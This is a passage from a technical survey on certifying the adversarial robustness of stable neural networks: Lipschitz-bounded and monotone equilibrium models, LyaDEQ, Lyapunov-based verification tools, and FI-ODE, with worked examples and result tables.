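Their second formula lets the designer choose a Lipschitz constant γ for the whole map from input to class scores. For one neuron with input weight u and output weight c, a simple version requires

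1 − w ≥ (c² + u²)/(2γ)

Since c² + u² is at least 2|cu|, the sensitivity |cu|/(1 − w) can't exceed γ. Training can still increase u and c, but the formula then lowers w to compensate.

Revay and colleagues compared the resulting networks on MNIST. They estimated a lower bound on each network's sensitivity by searching for input changes with a large effect on its output, and measured accuracy under one-step gradient attacks with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5.

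| Network | Guaranteed bound | Largest sensitivity found | Error, unaltered | Error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.8% |
| Monotone | not reported | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% |
| γ = 5 | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 2.36% | 19.4% |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 7.41% | 14.4% |

For small γ, the bound is close to the sensitivity found. Imposing it did not slow training, as an epoch took 14.8 seconds with γ = 5 and 16.1 seconds without restrictions. The first two rows show that higher worst-case sensitivity does not always mean more errors under attack. The unrestricted network's worst-case sensitivity was 30 times that of the monotone network, but it made fewer errors. Its most sensitive inputs may lie far from the test images, or the one-step attack may have missed them. Revay and colleagues did not report certified accuracies.

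Both conditions measure changes by Euclidean length, while many attackers may change every pixel a little. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, therefore built a network called NEMON around the ℓ∞ norm. In its basic version, every row of W must satisfy

W_ii + Σ |W_ij| ≤ μ, summed over j ≠ i, with μ < 1

For the dynamics dz/dt = −z + ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), this condition ensures the diagonal dominance that SODEF's penalties only encourage. The dominance holds in every state, because a ReLU that is off leaves −1 on the diagonal of its row of the Jacobian and zeros elsewhere in that row. One can construct a W that meets the condition by taking any matrix T, subtracting each row's sum of absolute values from its diagonal entry, and adding μ to that entry.

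The fixed point then moves by at most ‖U‖/(1 − max(μ, 0)) times the change in the input, with both changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm. ‖U‖ is the largest row sum of absolute values in U. The denominator never exceeds 1, so strong negative feedback doesn't tighten this bound. For a neuron with w = −19, the monotone bound is |u|/20 and this bound is |u|.

On MNIST, NEMON's average best accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 97.6% for a monDEQ. Penalising the bound during training lowered it by two orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, Jafarpour and colleagues certified more images for NEMON than for a monDEQ in the ℓ∞ norm. Part of this advantage arises because they converted the monDEQ's Euclidean bound to the ℓ∞ norm by multiplying it by the square root of the number of input values, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

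Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed that monDEQs and several popular Lipschitz-bounded layers for ordinary networks are special cases of the Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*).

### What researchers have certified

If a Lipschitz bound shows that no score can change by more than δ, it certifies any label whose score leads every other score by more than 2δ. For ordinary deep networks, such bounds usually get much weaker with depth. In *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) avoided this with the bound ‖U‖/m, which doesn't depend on depth and requires computing only one matrix norm.

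To see how much this simple bound misses, Chen, Magron and colleagues analysed a monDEQ with 87 hidden neurons and m = 20 on MNIST in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021). They replaced y = ReLU(x) with the equivalent conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. Finding the largest lead a wrong class can gain under the permitted changes is then an optimisation problem with polynomial constraints, and such problems are generally NP-hard. They therefore relaxed it to a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. The program's optimal value is an upper bound on the true lead, so a negative value for every wrong class certifies the label.

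They tried three versions. The direct version bounds each wrong class's lead separately, the ellipsoid version encloses all reachable scores in one ellipsoid, and the Lipschitz version computes a single constant for all test images. The table gives the percentage of the first 100 test images that each method certified and the percentage that resisted a PGD attack.

| Limit on the change | Simple bound | Lipschitz version | Ellipsoid version | Direct version | Resisted PGD |
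|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ∞, 0.01 | 0% | 24% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 82% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

In the second row, the simple bound fails because converting from Euclidean length gives a constant of 824. After Chen and colleagues rescale the pixels, a label would need a lead of more than 53 points to be safe. The Lipschitz version lowers the constant to 109 and the required lead to about 7.

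Chen and colleagues concluded that monDEQs are much more robust to ℓ2 changes than to ℓ∞ changes, but equal limits in the two norms allow changes of very different sizes. An attacker who may change each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1 can make a change with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, which is 28 times the ℓ2 limit of 0.1 in the table.

The direct version took about 1,350 seconds per image, because it solves up to nine programs of 150 seconds each. The ellipsoid version took 500 seconds per image. The Lipschitz version took 1,500 seconds but only had to run once. Matrix size also limits the method, because the optimization solver could only handle matrices with fewer than 5,000 rows. For this network, the matrices had 872 rows in the direct and ellipsoid versions and 1,937 in the Lipschitz version. Müller and colleagues (2021) developed a more scalable verifier in *Effective Certification of Monotone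 Deep Equilibrium Models*. It applies the steps of the solver that finds the network's equilibrium to whole sets of states, and checks whether the resulting set lies inside an earlier one.

Interval arithmetic is much cheaper. It follows a lower and an upper limit for each neuron instead of a single value. In an equilibrium model these limits depend on each other, so they must themselves solve a fixed-point equation. For the neuron z = ReLU(−3z + x), with x between 3.9 and 4.1, the limits l and u must satisfy

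u = ReLU(−3l + 4.1), l = ReLU(−3u + 3.9)

The true fixed point is x/4, which lies between 0.975 and 1.025. But the interval equations have three solutions, and the only one with l below u is l = 0 and u = 4.1. So a network can have a unique stable equilibrium even when its interval equations have several solutions and give bounds so loose that they are almost useless.

Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, restricted the weights further so that the interval equation always has exactly one solution. For a single neuron with a negative weight w, this requires w > −1. The intervals can still be loose. With w = −0.5 and the same range of x, they are three times as wide as the true range.

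*CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) trained equilibrium models specifically for certification by bound propagation. At ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the models' certified accuracy was 35.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.6% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the 35.8% that Melis and colleagues reached with certified training of an ordinary network, so the equilibrium structure gave no clear advantage on that dataset.

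Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, used a method that needs no stability condition at all. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. If that class has probability at least p > 1/2, the label is constant within a Euclidean radius of

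R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. Gao and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network.

On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was 45% at radius 0.5 and 23% at radius 1. An ordinary residual network reached 41% and 23% with the same procedure. They certified ImageNet classifiers with 33% accuracy at radius 1. Certifying each ImageNet image took 88 seconds because the network had to solve for a new fixed point for every noisy copy.

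They reduced this to 27 seconds by starting the solver for each copy from the previous copy's solution. With so few solver steps, a result can depend on its starting point, so the votes may not be independent. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing a random sample of the results from scratch and lowering the estimate of p to allow for disagreements. The faster method had the same certified accuracy at those radii. In a monDEQ, running the solver to convergence would remove the dependence, since every starting state leads to the same fixed point.

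Smoothing is less suitable for ℓ∞ attacks. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) points to theoretical limits on using it with that norm. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every value has Euclidean length 1.74, and Gao and colleagues certified only 12% of images at the smaller radius of 1.5.

Work from 2026 addresses practical drawbacks of the guarantees. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato (2026) restructured a larger image model so that its fixed-point iterations provably converge in both training and use. This made it up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, with a small loss of accuracy. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies the effect of rounding the weights. Rounding W directly can break the form that guarantees stability, but if it changes W by a matrix of norm r < m, the network still has a margin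 of at least m − r. Its sensitivity bound then rises from ‖U‖/m to ‖U‖/(m − r), provided U stays the same.

### Removing the unstable part of the dynamics

All these networks get their stability from a restriction on a weight matrix. Manek and Kolter (2019) found a way to start from any learned dynamics f instead. They train f together with a Lyapunov function V and correct f wherever V would not fall fast enough. The corrected dynamics are

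f̂(z) = f(z) − ∇V(z) · max(0, ∇V(z) · f(z) + κV(z)) / ‖∇V(z)‖²

If V already falls at a rate of at least κV, the correction is zero. Otherwise, it changes the velocity along the gradient of V by the smallest amount that makes V fall at exactly that rate. The result is the projection of f onto the set of permitted velocities.

For example, let V = ‖z‖² and κ = 1, and suppose the state is (1, 0) and f is (3, 2). The gradient of V is (2, 0), so V would rise at a rate of 6, although it should fall at a rate of 1. The correction subtracts (3.5, 0) from f and leaves (−0.5, 2). The state still moves sideways, but it now also moves toward the origin at the required speed.

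V must have no flat points away from the equilibrium, because the formula divides by the size of V's gradient. Manek and Kolter ensure this by building V from a convex network plus a multiple of ‖z‖², as Zubov-Net also does for its functions. V is then zero at the origin and increases along every ray from it. For any learned weights, the corrected dynamics satisfy dV/dt ≤ −κV away from the origin, so the origin is exponentially stable and attracts every state.

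This is too much stability for a classifier in which the image only sets the starting state.

### LyaDEQ

*Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (Chu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) applies the projection to deep equilibrium models. Its classifier, LyaDEQ, has a feature extractor, an equilibrium layer, a module with the projection, and a final part that includes a layer with orthogonal weights. Chu, Wei and colleagues added the orthogonal layer to keep the fixed points of different classes apart, since fixed points close together can have only small stable neighbourhoods.

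To treat the equilibrium layer g as a dynamical system, they set F(z) = g(z, x) − z and apply the projection to F at the fixed point z*. This doesn't make z* stable. F is zero at z*, but V is zero only at the origin, so V(z*) is positive for any other fixed point. As printed, the formula then gives

F̂(z*) = −κV(z*) · ∇V(z*) / ‖∇V(z*)‖²

This is not zero, so z* is no longer an equilibrium of the corrected system, whose only equilibrium is the origin. If V is ‖z‖², the formula simplifies to −κz*/2, so the module multiplies each fixed point by a constant, which the next layer can undo. With a learned V, the module computes a more complicated function of z*, but the classifier still applies it only once and no state converges.

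Even if the projection did make z* stable, the guarantee would cover small changes to the state z, not to the input x. Chu and colleagues argue that stability lets the model resist small initial perturbations. But an equilibrium model usually starts its solver from z = 0 for every image, and an attacker alters x, which changes the equation and moves the fixed point. As in the system dz/dt = −z + 100x, a fixed point can attract every state and still move a long way when the input changes slightly. Nothing in LyaDEQ limits this movement.

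Chu and colleagues tested accuracy with PGD and reported no certified radii. LyaDEQ and their ordinary equilibrium model (DEQ) had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but LyaDEQ did better under attack:

| Accuracy under PGD | DEQ, 2/255 | DEQ, 8/255 | LyaDEQ, 2/255 | LyaDEQ, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0% | 45.2% | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| SVHN | 67.1% | 51.2% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.4% | 11.1% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
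| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 19.6% |

These figures are doubtful evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10, changes of 2/255 lower LyaDEQ's accuracy from 87.9% to 45.0%, but changes four times as large lower it by only one more percentage point. The attacks were also short, with two steps at 2/255 and ten at 8/255. An ordinary residual network with no defence kept 36.6% accuracy under the same attack at 8/255, so the attack was weak, as in the Zubov-Net tests.

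The MNIST results are odd even for the ordinary model, which lost half its accuracy under changes of 2/255, whereas Chen and colleagues proved that their small monDEQ keeps 99 of 100 labels correct under slightly larger changes. Wei and Kolter's interval-based network kept 94.6% accuracy at 8/255 in Chu and colleagues' own test, although it did worse than LyaDEQ on the other three data sets.

Chu and colleagues' results are also anomalous when they combine LyaDEQ with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72.4% under an iterated gradient attack and 48.3% under PGD, which is almost the same attack but first adds random noise to the image. The 24-point gap suggests that gradients at the unaltered image are of little use to the attacker, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

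A guarantee for LyaDEQ would require bounds on how far a change in the image moves the extracted features, how far the change in features moves the fixed point, and how much the projection and final layers magnify the result. A monotone layer provides the second bound, ‖U‖/m. If a feature extractor comes before the layer, the bound from image to fixed point is ‖U‖/m multiplied by the extractor's Lipschitz constant.

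## Verifying the stability condition on a trained network

Most trained classifiers have no built-in guarantee of stability, so any proof has to come after training. With the weights fixed, the proof must show that an inequality such as ∇V · f < 0 holds at every state in a region, not only at sampled ones. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on the number of dimensions.

### From an equilibrium to a candidate region

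The first step is to find an equilibrium, a state q where f(q) = 0. Newton's method does this by repeatedly replacing z with z − J⁻¹ · f(z), where J is the Jacobian of f at z. The states that training images reach at time T make good starting points. For the one-neuron classifier dz/dt = −z + tanh(2z), Newton's method goes from 0.9 to 0.9590 and then 0.9575.

A computed root is only approximate, so a proof also has to show that a true root lies nearby. In one dimension a change of sign is enough, and f is positive at 0.957 and negative at 0.958, so it has a root between them. In higher dimensions one can check the row conditions on a box, which would have proved that SODEF's equilibria exist. The proof doesn't have to rule out other equilibria separately. V can't decrease at an equilibrium, so if it decreases everywhere in a region except at q, the region contains no other equilibrium.

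In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) trained a controller together with a neural Lyapunov function and checked the result with a solver. Li and colleagues point out that this method doesn't ensure that the controller holds the system still at the target state. The target may therefore not be an equilibrium, which makes the convergence guarantee unsound.

The next step is to compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian A at q. If they all have negative real parts, one chooses a positive definite matrix Q, usually the identity, and solves the Lyapunov equation

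AᵀP + PA = −Q

This has exactly one solution P, which is also positive definite. With u = z − q, the candidate Lyapunov function is V = uᵀPu. Close to q the dynamics are approximately du/dt = Au, so

dV/dt ≈ uᵀ(AᵀP + PA)u = −uᵀQu

which is negative for every nonzero u. In the example, A is −0.834 and Q = 1 gives P = 0.6, so V = 0.6(z − q)². Solving the equation takes only linear algebra, and a computer can do it in seconds for a state with 512 dimensions.

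In one dimension this V is a multiple of the squared distance, but in higher dimensions P can make it very different. Under the stable matrix with rows (−1, 100) and (0, −1), some disturbances grow before they decay, so squared distance isn't a Lyapunov function. With Q equal to the identity, the equation gives a P with rows (0.5, 25) and (25, 2500.5), and the resulting V is a Lyapunov function. Its sublevel sets are ellipses about 100 times as long as they are wide, so the largest ball that fits inside one is small compared with the set.

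The approximation holds only near q, so we still need to find the largest c for which V decreases throughout the set {V ≤ c}. The simple approach is bisection, which tries one value of c after another and repeats the proof each time. Li and colleagues avoid this repetition. When their verifier finds a state where V does not decrease, it lowers c just enough to exclude that state and keeps the parts of the proof it has already completed.

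### Proving the decrease cell by cell

One sublevel set of V extends from 0.5 to about 1.415. In the part of this set below q, V decreases exactly where −z + tanh(2z) is positive. Interval arithmetic can prove that this expression is positive for a range of states at once by bounding each term separately.

On the cell [0.5, 0.9], −z is at least −0.9 and tanh(2z) is at least tanh(1), or 0.76. Their sum is therefore at least −0.14, which proves nothing. The true minimum on this cell is 0.047, but the bound takes z to be 0.9 in one term and 0.5 in the other. On a narrower cell the two values can't differ as much, so the bound improves:

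| Cell | Lower bound on −z + tanh(2z) |
|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.9] | −0.14 |
| [0.5, 0.6] | 0.16 |
| [0.6, 0.7] | 0.13 |
| [0.7, 0.8] | 0.09 |
| [0.8, 0.9] | 0.02 |

The four narrow cells together prove the decrease from 0.5 to 0.9.

However, splitting cells can't verify the condition all the way to the equilibrium q. On a cell from a to b, the lower bound is f(a) − (b − a), so the cell must be narrower than f(a), the speed at its left end. This speed approaches zero near q. Starting from 0.5, the widest cells that work end just below 0.762, 0.909, 0.949 and 0.956, and no finite number of them reaches q. At q the decrease is zero, so a strict inequality fails there however narrow the cell is.

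A small ball around q therefore needs a different argument. The derivative of f is 1 − 2tanh²(2z), which is below −0.79 for all z ≥ 0.9. Since f is decreasing there and is zero at q, it is positive between 0.9 and q and negative above q. V therefore decreases at every state above 0.9 except q. Together with the four cells, this proves that every state from 0.5 to 1.415 converges to q. In higher dimensions, the corresponding test is whether JᵀP + PJ is negative definite for every Jacobian J in the ball.

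Many verifiers skip this step and leave out the ball. Li and colleagues, for example, exclude a small sublevel set {V ≤ c₁} and prove that V decreases along trajectories in the band between c₁ and a larger value c₂. This still guarantees that every trajectory starting in {V ≤ c₂} enters the smaller set in finite time and stays there, provided trajectories can't escape through the edge of the domain. That can be enough for a classifier if the final layer gives every state in the smaller set the same label and trajectories reach it by time T.

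### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic is wasteful because it forgets that both terms contain the same z. A method called CROWN avoids this by bounding each nonlinear function between two straight lines instead of two constants. On [0.5, 0.9], the curve tanh(2z) lies above the chord that joins its end points, 0.530 + 0.463z. Therefore

−z + tanh(2z) ≥ 0.530 − 0.537z ≥ 0.047

This is the true minimum, so a single cell is enough.

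CROWN passes linear bounds backward through a whole network, from the quantity of interest to the input. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines this with splitting the domain into smaller cells. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The program first uses gradients to search for a violation. If it finds none, it bounds the condition over the whole domain. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the domain in two and tries again on each half. It may cut the longest edge or the one along which the linear bound changes most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once.

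The program only accepts boxes, but Lyapunov theory uses a sublevel set. Li and colleagues therefore use the program to prove that, at every state in a surrounding box, either V decreases fast enough or V lies outside the range from c₁ to c₂. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box would often fail in the corners, even when the sublevel set is fine. A separate check confirms that the flow does not point outward at any state on the surface of the box where V ≤ c₂.

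### Exact analysis of ReLU networks

ReLU networks allow a different approach because they are piecewise affine. The states that turn on the same ReLUs form a region with flat sides, and within that region the network computes f(z) = Az + b for a fixed matrix A and vector b.

Replacing tanh(2z) in the one-neuron classifier with a function that rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 gives

dz/dt = −z − 1 + ReLU(2z + 1) − ReLU(2z − 1)

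This system has three regions. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, dz/dt = z, with an equilibrium at 0. Above 0.5, dz/dt = 1 − z, with an equilibrium at 1, and below −0.5, dz/dt = −1 − z, with an equilibrium at −1. Each of these points lies in the region whose equation gives it, so all three equilibria are real. With V = (z − 1)², dV/dt is 2z(z − 1) in the middle region and −2(z − 1)² in the upper one. It is negative for z between 0 and 2 except at z = 1, which proves, without splitting any cells, that every state in this range converges to z = 1.

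Kokkalis (2018), in *LMI-based Stability Analysis for Learning Control*, used this structure to find the equilibria of ReLU networks trained to model physical systems, including a cart balancing a pole. He estimated their regions of attraction with linear matrix inequalities, which are convex constraints that standard software can solve. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a stable network may not satisfy them.

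The difficulty is the number of regions. N neurons have 2^N on-off patterns, though most of them usually don't occur. A single layer of 64 neurons can divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. In ten dimensions the limit is about 180 billion, and in 64 or more it is 2^64. A better algorithm can't be expected to remove this difficulty in general, since exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the Lyapunov function V is itself a ReLU network, deciding whether V is positive away from the equilibrium is co-NP-complete. One state where V fails this condition refutes the claim, but no known method can always confirm a valid V quickly.

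Typical networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues listed every region of a 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs in eight seconds. They found 39,835 regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. For a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, they found 6.4 million regions in 16 minutes.

The program then uses the regions to check V. Within a region V is affine, so its smallest value is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to determine whether V is positive. The gradient of V is also constant within a region, so the program only has to bound the dynamics f, which it does with linear bounds and splitting. If the check fails in some regions, the program returns a violating state from each, and V is then trained further on those states.

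### How the provers compare

Sum-of-squares programming applies when f and V are polynomials. It tries to write the rate at which V decreases as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative anywhere. Finding the squares is a semidefinite program, like the ones Chen and colleagues solved for monotone equilibrium models. A polynomial of degree 4 in 512 variables needs a matrix with 131,841 rows, whereas their solver could only handle fewer than 5,000. Polynomials may also be the wrong choice of V. The system

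dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y

converges to the origin from every state, yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for a state that violates the condition and try to prove that none exists. The solver dReal handles functions such as tanh and sine, up to a small numerical tolerance. *Neural Lyapunov Control* used a solver of this type, as did *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), whose V adds a neural network to a quadratic function. In tests by Li and colleagues on six two-dimensional systems, dReal took from 114 seconds to almost 11 hours, while alpha-beta-CROWN took three or four seconds.

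Mixed-integer programming encodes each ReLU exactly, using linear inequalities and a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The answer is exact, but the solver may have to search a huge number of on/off combinations. The method also requires piecewise-linear dynamics. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, met this requirement by replacing the dynamics with a neural network trained to approximate them. Such a proof covers the real system only if the network's error is also bounded. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability benchmark that makes the same substitution, using a ReLU network to model the dynamics of a drone flying in a vertical plane.

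Reachability analysis encloses a set of starting states in a simple shape and computes another shape that contains all the states they can reach by time T. If the final layer gives every point in that second shape the same label, this proves the label for all the starting states. The method requires neither an equilibrium nor a Lyapunov function. However, the enclosure grows at each step, and Huang and colleagues say that existing methods of this kind are limited to linear or low-dimensional neural ODEs.

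| Method | What it handles | Can it always settle the question? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | Polynomials | No, because some positive polynomials are not sums of squares | Limited by the size of the matrix |
| SMT | Most smooth functions | Up to a tolerance, given enough time | Seven-dimensional epidemic model, but no answer for a four-dimensional cart and pole |
| Mixed-integer programming | Piecewise-linear functions | Yes, given enough time | Relatively shallow ReLU networks |
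| Linear bounds with splitting | Most network operations | Yes, given enough time, if the condition holds with a margin | Four-dimensional cart and pole in 21 hours |
| ReLU region enumeration | ReLU Lyapunov functions with smooth dynamics | As for linear bounds | Ten-dimensional epidemic model |
| Reachability | Motion up to a set time | No, because the enclosure may be too large | Linear or low-dimensional neural ODEs |

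### The largest systems with proofs

Control researchers have moved from SMT solvers toward neural network verifiers because the verifiers are faster. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses them for controllers that see only part of the system's state. This is harder because the controller has to estimate the rest, and the estimation error adds dimensions to the problem. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) splits cells during training to make the trained functions easier to verify.

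The time needed for proofs about continuous-time systems still grows quickly with the dimension of the state. The condition ∇V · f multiplies two functions of the state, and linear bounds on products are loose. Li and colleagues proved the two-dimensional systems in a few seconds each, but needed 76,443 seconds (about 21 hours) for the four-dimensional cart and pole. For a six-dimensional drone, they needed 58 hours to prove only that trajectories can't leave one sublevel set, and they didn't prove convergence.

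Yarbrough and colleagues verified the highest-dimensional system, a ten-dimensional model of an epidemic in a network of ten groups. Their program found a Lyapunov function and proved it valid in 77 seconds. An SMT-based tool called Fossil solved the seven-dimensional version in four of five attempts and exceeded the one-hour limit on the eight-dimensional one. Two leading network verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, only had to check the finished functions, but both timed out on every version with seven or more dimensions.

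The epidemic model is unusually easy for a ten-dimensional system. Infection levels can't be negative, so if the model's linear part is stable, a suitably weighted sum of the levels is a Lyapunov function. The Lyapunov function the program found for ten groups had only 107 regions. A robot arm with a four-dimensional state and a neural controller needed 3,010 regions and 53 minutes.

These proofs also cover less than Yarbrough and colleagues suggest. The researchers describe the whole box of states as certified, but their tests check that V decreases inside the box, not that trajectories stay there. For the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, one of their boxes extends to x = 100 and y = 10. At that corner x rises at a rate of 900, so the state leaves the box at once. The proof does establish convergence from any sublevel set of V that lies wholly inside the box, apart from a hole around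 the equilibrium. The hole's radius is 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil and 10⁻² for another SMT-based tool.

When researchers cannot prove stability, they use statistics instead. Li and colleagues trained a controller for a twelve-dimensional drone, simulated a million trajectories from random states in the estimated region of attraction, and found that all of them converged. If a share p of the states failed to converge, a million random samples would all converge with probability at most e^(−1,000,000p). This gives 99.9% confidence that fewer than seven states in a million fail to converge. *SCORE* (2026) applies extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to regions of attraction.

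Such certificates suit random disturbances better than attackers, who would search for the failures. In twelve dimensions, a ball with 32% of the radius of a larger ball has only a millionth of its volume, so a small share of failing states can still fill a wide region. Longer gradient searches on the same drone often found states where V failed to decrease, even though every sampled trajectory converged.

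### FI-ODE: a proof for an image classifier

Huang and colleagues provide the most complete example of this procedure for a classifier. They prove that a set of states is forward invariant rather than looking for an equilibrium. The set, S, contains the states η in which the correct class y has the highest probability. Every trajectory starts with all ten probabilities equal to 0.1, which is on the boundary of S whichever class is correct. If the flow points strictly into S everywhere on its boundary, the state enters S immediately and never leaves. The classifier then gives label y at every later time, so the proof doesn't depend on T.

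Such a proof needs a bounded boundary, because a finite number of cells can't cover an unbounded one. Ordinary class scores can take any value, so the state η is instead a list of class probabilities, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. The set of all such lists is called the probability simplex. A network outputs a velocity for η, and solving a small optimisation problem then gives the nearest velocity that keeps η in the simplex.

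Huang and colleagues' condition for robust forward invariance requires V to fall at a rate of at least ε · L_V · L_f on this boundary. This means that wherever class j is tied with y for the highest probability, y's probability must rise faster than j's by at least that amount. L_V is √2, and they set L_f to 1 by using orthogonal layers, which preserve Euclidean length when they are square. For an ℓ2 change of ε = 0.141, the two rates must therefore differ by at least 0.2.

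Without the orthogonal layers, a network could have a much larger L_f, which would make the condition impossible to meet. The optimisation step limits how fast a probability can fall, and its settings cap the lead in speed at about 2, so no image can pass at ε = 0.141 if L_f is above 10. In an ordinary network, the usual estimate of L_f is the product of the layers' matrix norms, which easily exceeds 10.

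The condition must still be checked at every boundary state. Huang and colleagues take the lattice of points on the simplex whose coordinates are multiples of 1/N, and keep those where y ties for the highest probability. They prove that every boundary state is within 1/N of one of these points in each coordinate. At N = 40, the Euclidean distance between the two is at most √10/40, or 0.079. If the dynamics also have Lipschitz constant 1 in η, the lead in speed can fall by at most 0.112 over that distance. A lead of 0.312 at every one of these lattice points therefore proves the label. At N = 20, the coarser lattice requires a lead of 0.424.

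CROWN gives a tighter bound around each point but takes longer:

| N | Lattice points in the whole simplex | Points on the boundary | Method | Time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,015,005 | 367,000 | Lipschitz | 1.03 s | 0% |
| 30 | 211,915,132 | 5.5 million | Lipschitz | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| 40 | 2,054,455,634 | 41.3 million | Lipschitz | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| 40 | 2,054,455,634 | 41.3 million | CROWN | 240 s | 42.27% |

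Huang and colleagues don't say whether the times are per image. If they are, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with CROWN would take about 28 days on one graphics processor. The CROWN result is also more reliable, because it bounds the optimisation step separately. The orthogonal layers restrict the network's sensitivity to η, but the optimisation step has its own limits, which change about twice as fast as η, and the Lipschitz calculation doesn't account for this.

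Huang and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one component, all on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.141:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| LyaNet with the Lipschitz restriction | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| LyaNet with adaptive sampling, no Lipschitz restriction | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
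| Full method | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

Lyapunov training accounts for most of the gain in certified accuracy. Adaptive sampling, which gradually moves the training states into the correct class's region, adds less than one percentage point to certified accuracy but raises ordinary accuracy by five points.

The model in the third row classified more images correctly under attack than any other model, but the method could not certify any of them. Even with the full method, certified accuracy is 25 percentage points below robust accuracy. On MNIST, the full method certified 95.75% of images at ε = 0.1 and 81.65% at ε = 0.2.

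### What each dimension costs

If a ten-dimensional region is divided into ten cells along each axis, it has 10¹⁰ cells, and a computer that checks a billion cells per second would finish in ten seconds. But a feature extractor often produces 512 numbers, and a 512-dimensional region divided the same way has 10⁵¹² cells. Proving forward invariance requires checking only the boundary, which reduces the exponent by just one.

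Uncertain parameters increase verification time in the same way as extra dimensions. Huang and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds to prove that a segway with a three-dimensional state stays within its safe set. Allowing each of the segway's physical parameters to vary by 2% raised this to 3,285 seconds, because the grid then had to cover combinations of parameters as well as states.

FI-ODE's lattice also grows with the number of classes. At N = 20, it has ten million points for ten classes and about 2.5 × 10²² for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Restricting the lattice to the boundary would still leave too many points to check, so the method would need a different way to cover the simplex.

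Better bounds reduce the number of cells, but that number still grows with dimension. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the second and third derivatives of its networks so that each cell can be larger, and splits cells on a graphics processor. It reports much shorter verification times on six systems, but describes very high-dimensional systems as a fundamental challenge because the computation required still rises rapidly with dimension. Compositional methods, which verify weakly connected parts of a system separately, can help with some physical networks, but the layers of a classifier usually mix all the coordinates, so it may have no such parts.

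A designer can avoid some of this computation by choosing a system that is easier to verify. A monotone equilibrium network needs no cells, because one matrix inequality covers all its states. FI-ODE needs cells only for a state with ten coordinates that sum to 1. The lattice doesn't have to include the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, because the constant L_f accounts for every permitted change to them.

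## Turning stability into a guaranteed input radius

A proof that states flow to the right equilibrium, or never leave the correct class, is about the network's hidden states, but an attacker changes the input pixels. Turning the proof into a certified radius requires bounding how far a change in the pixels can move the hidden state, then checking that the final layer still assigns the right label to the state at time T.

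### From a region of attraction to an input radius

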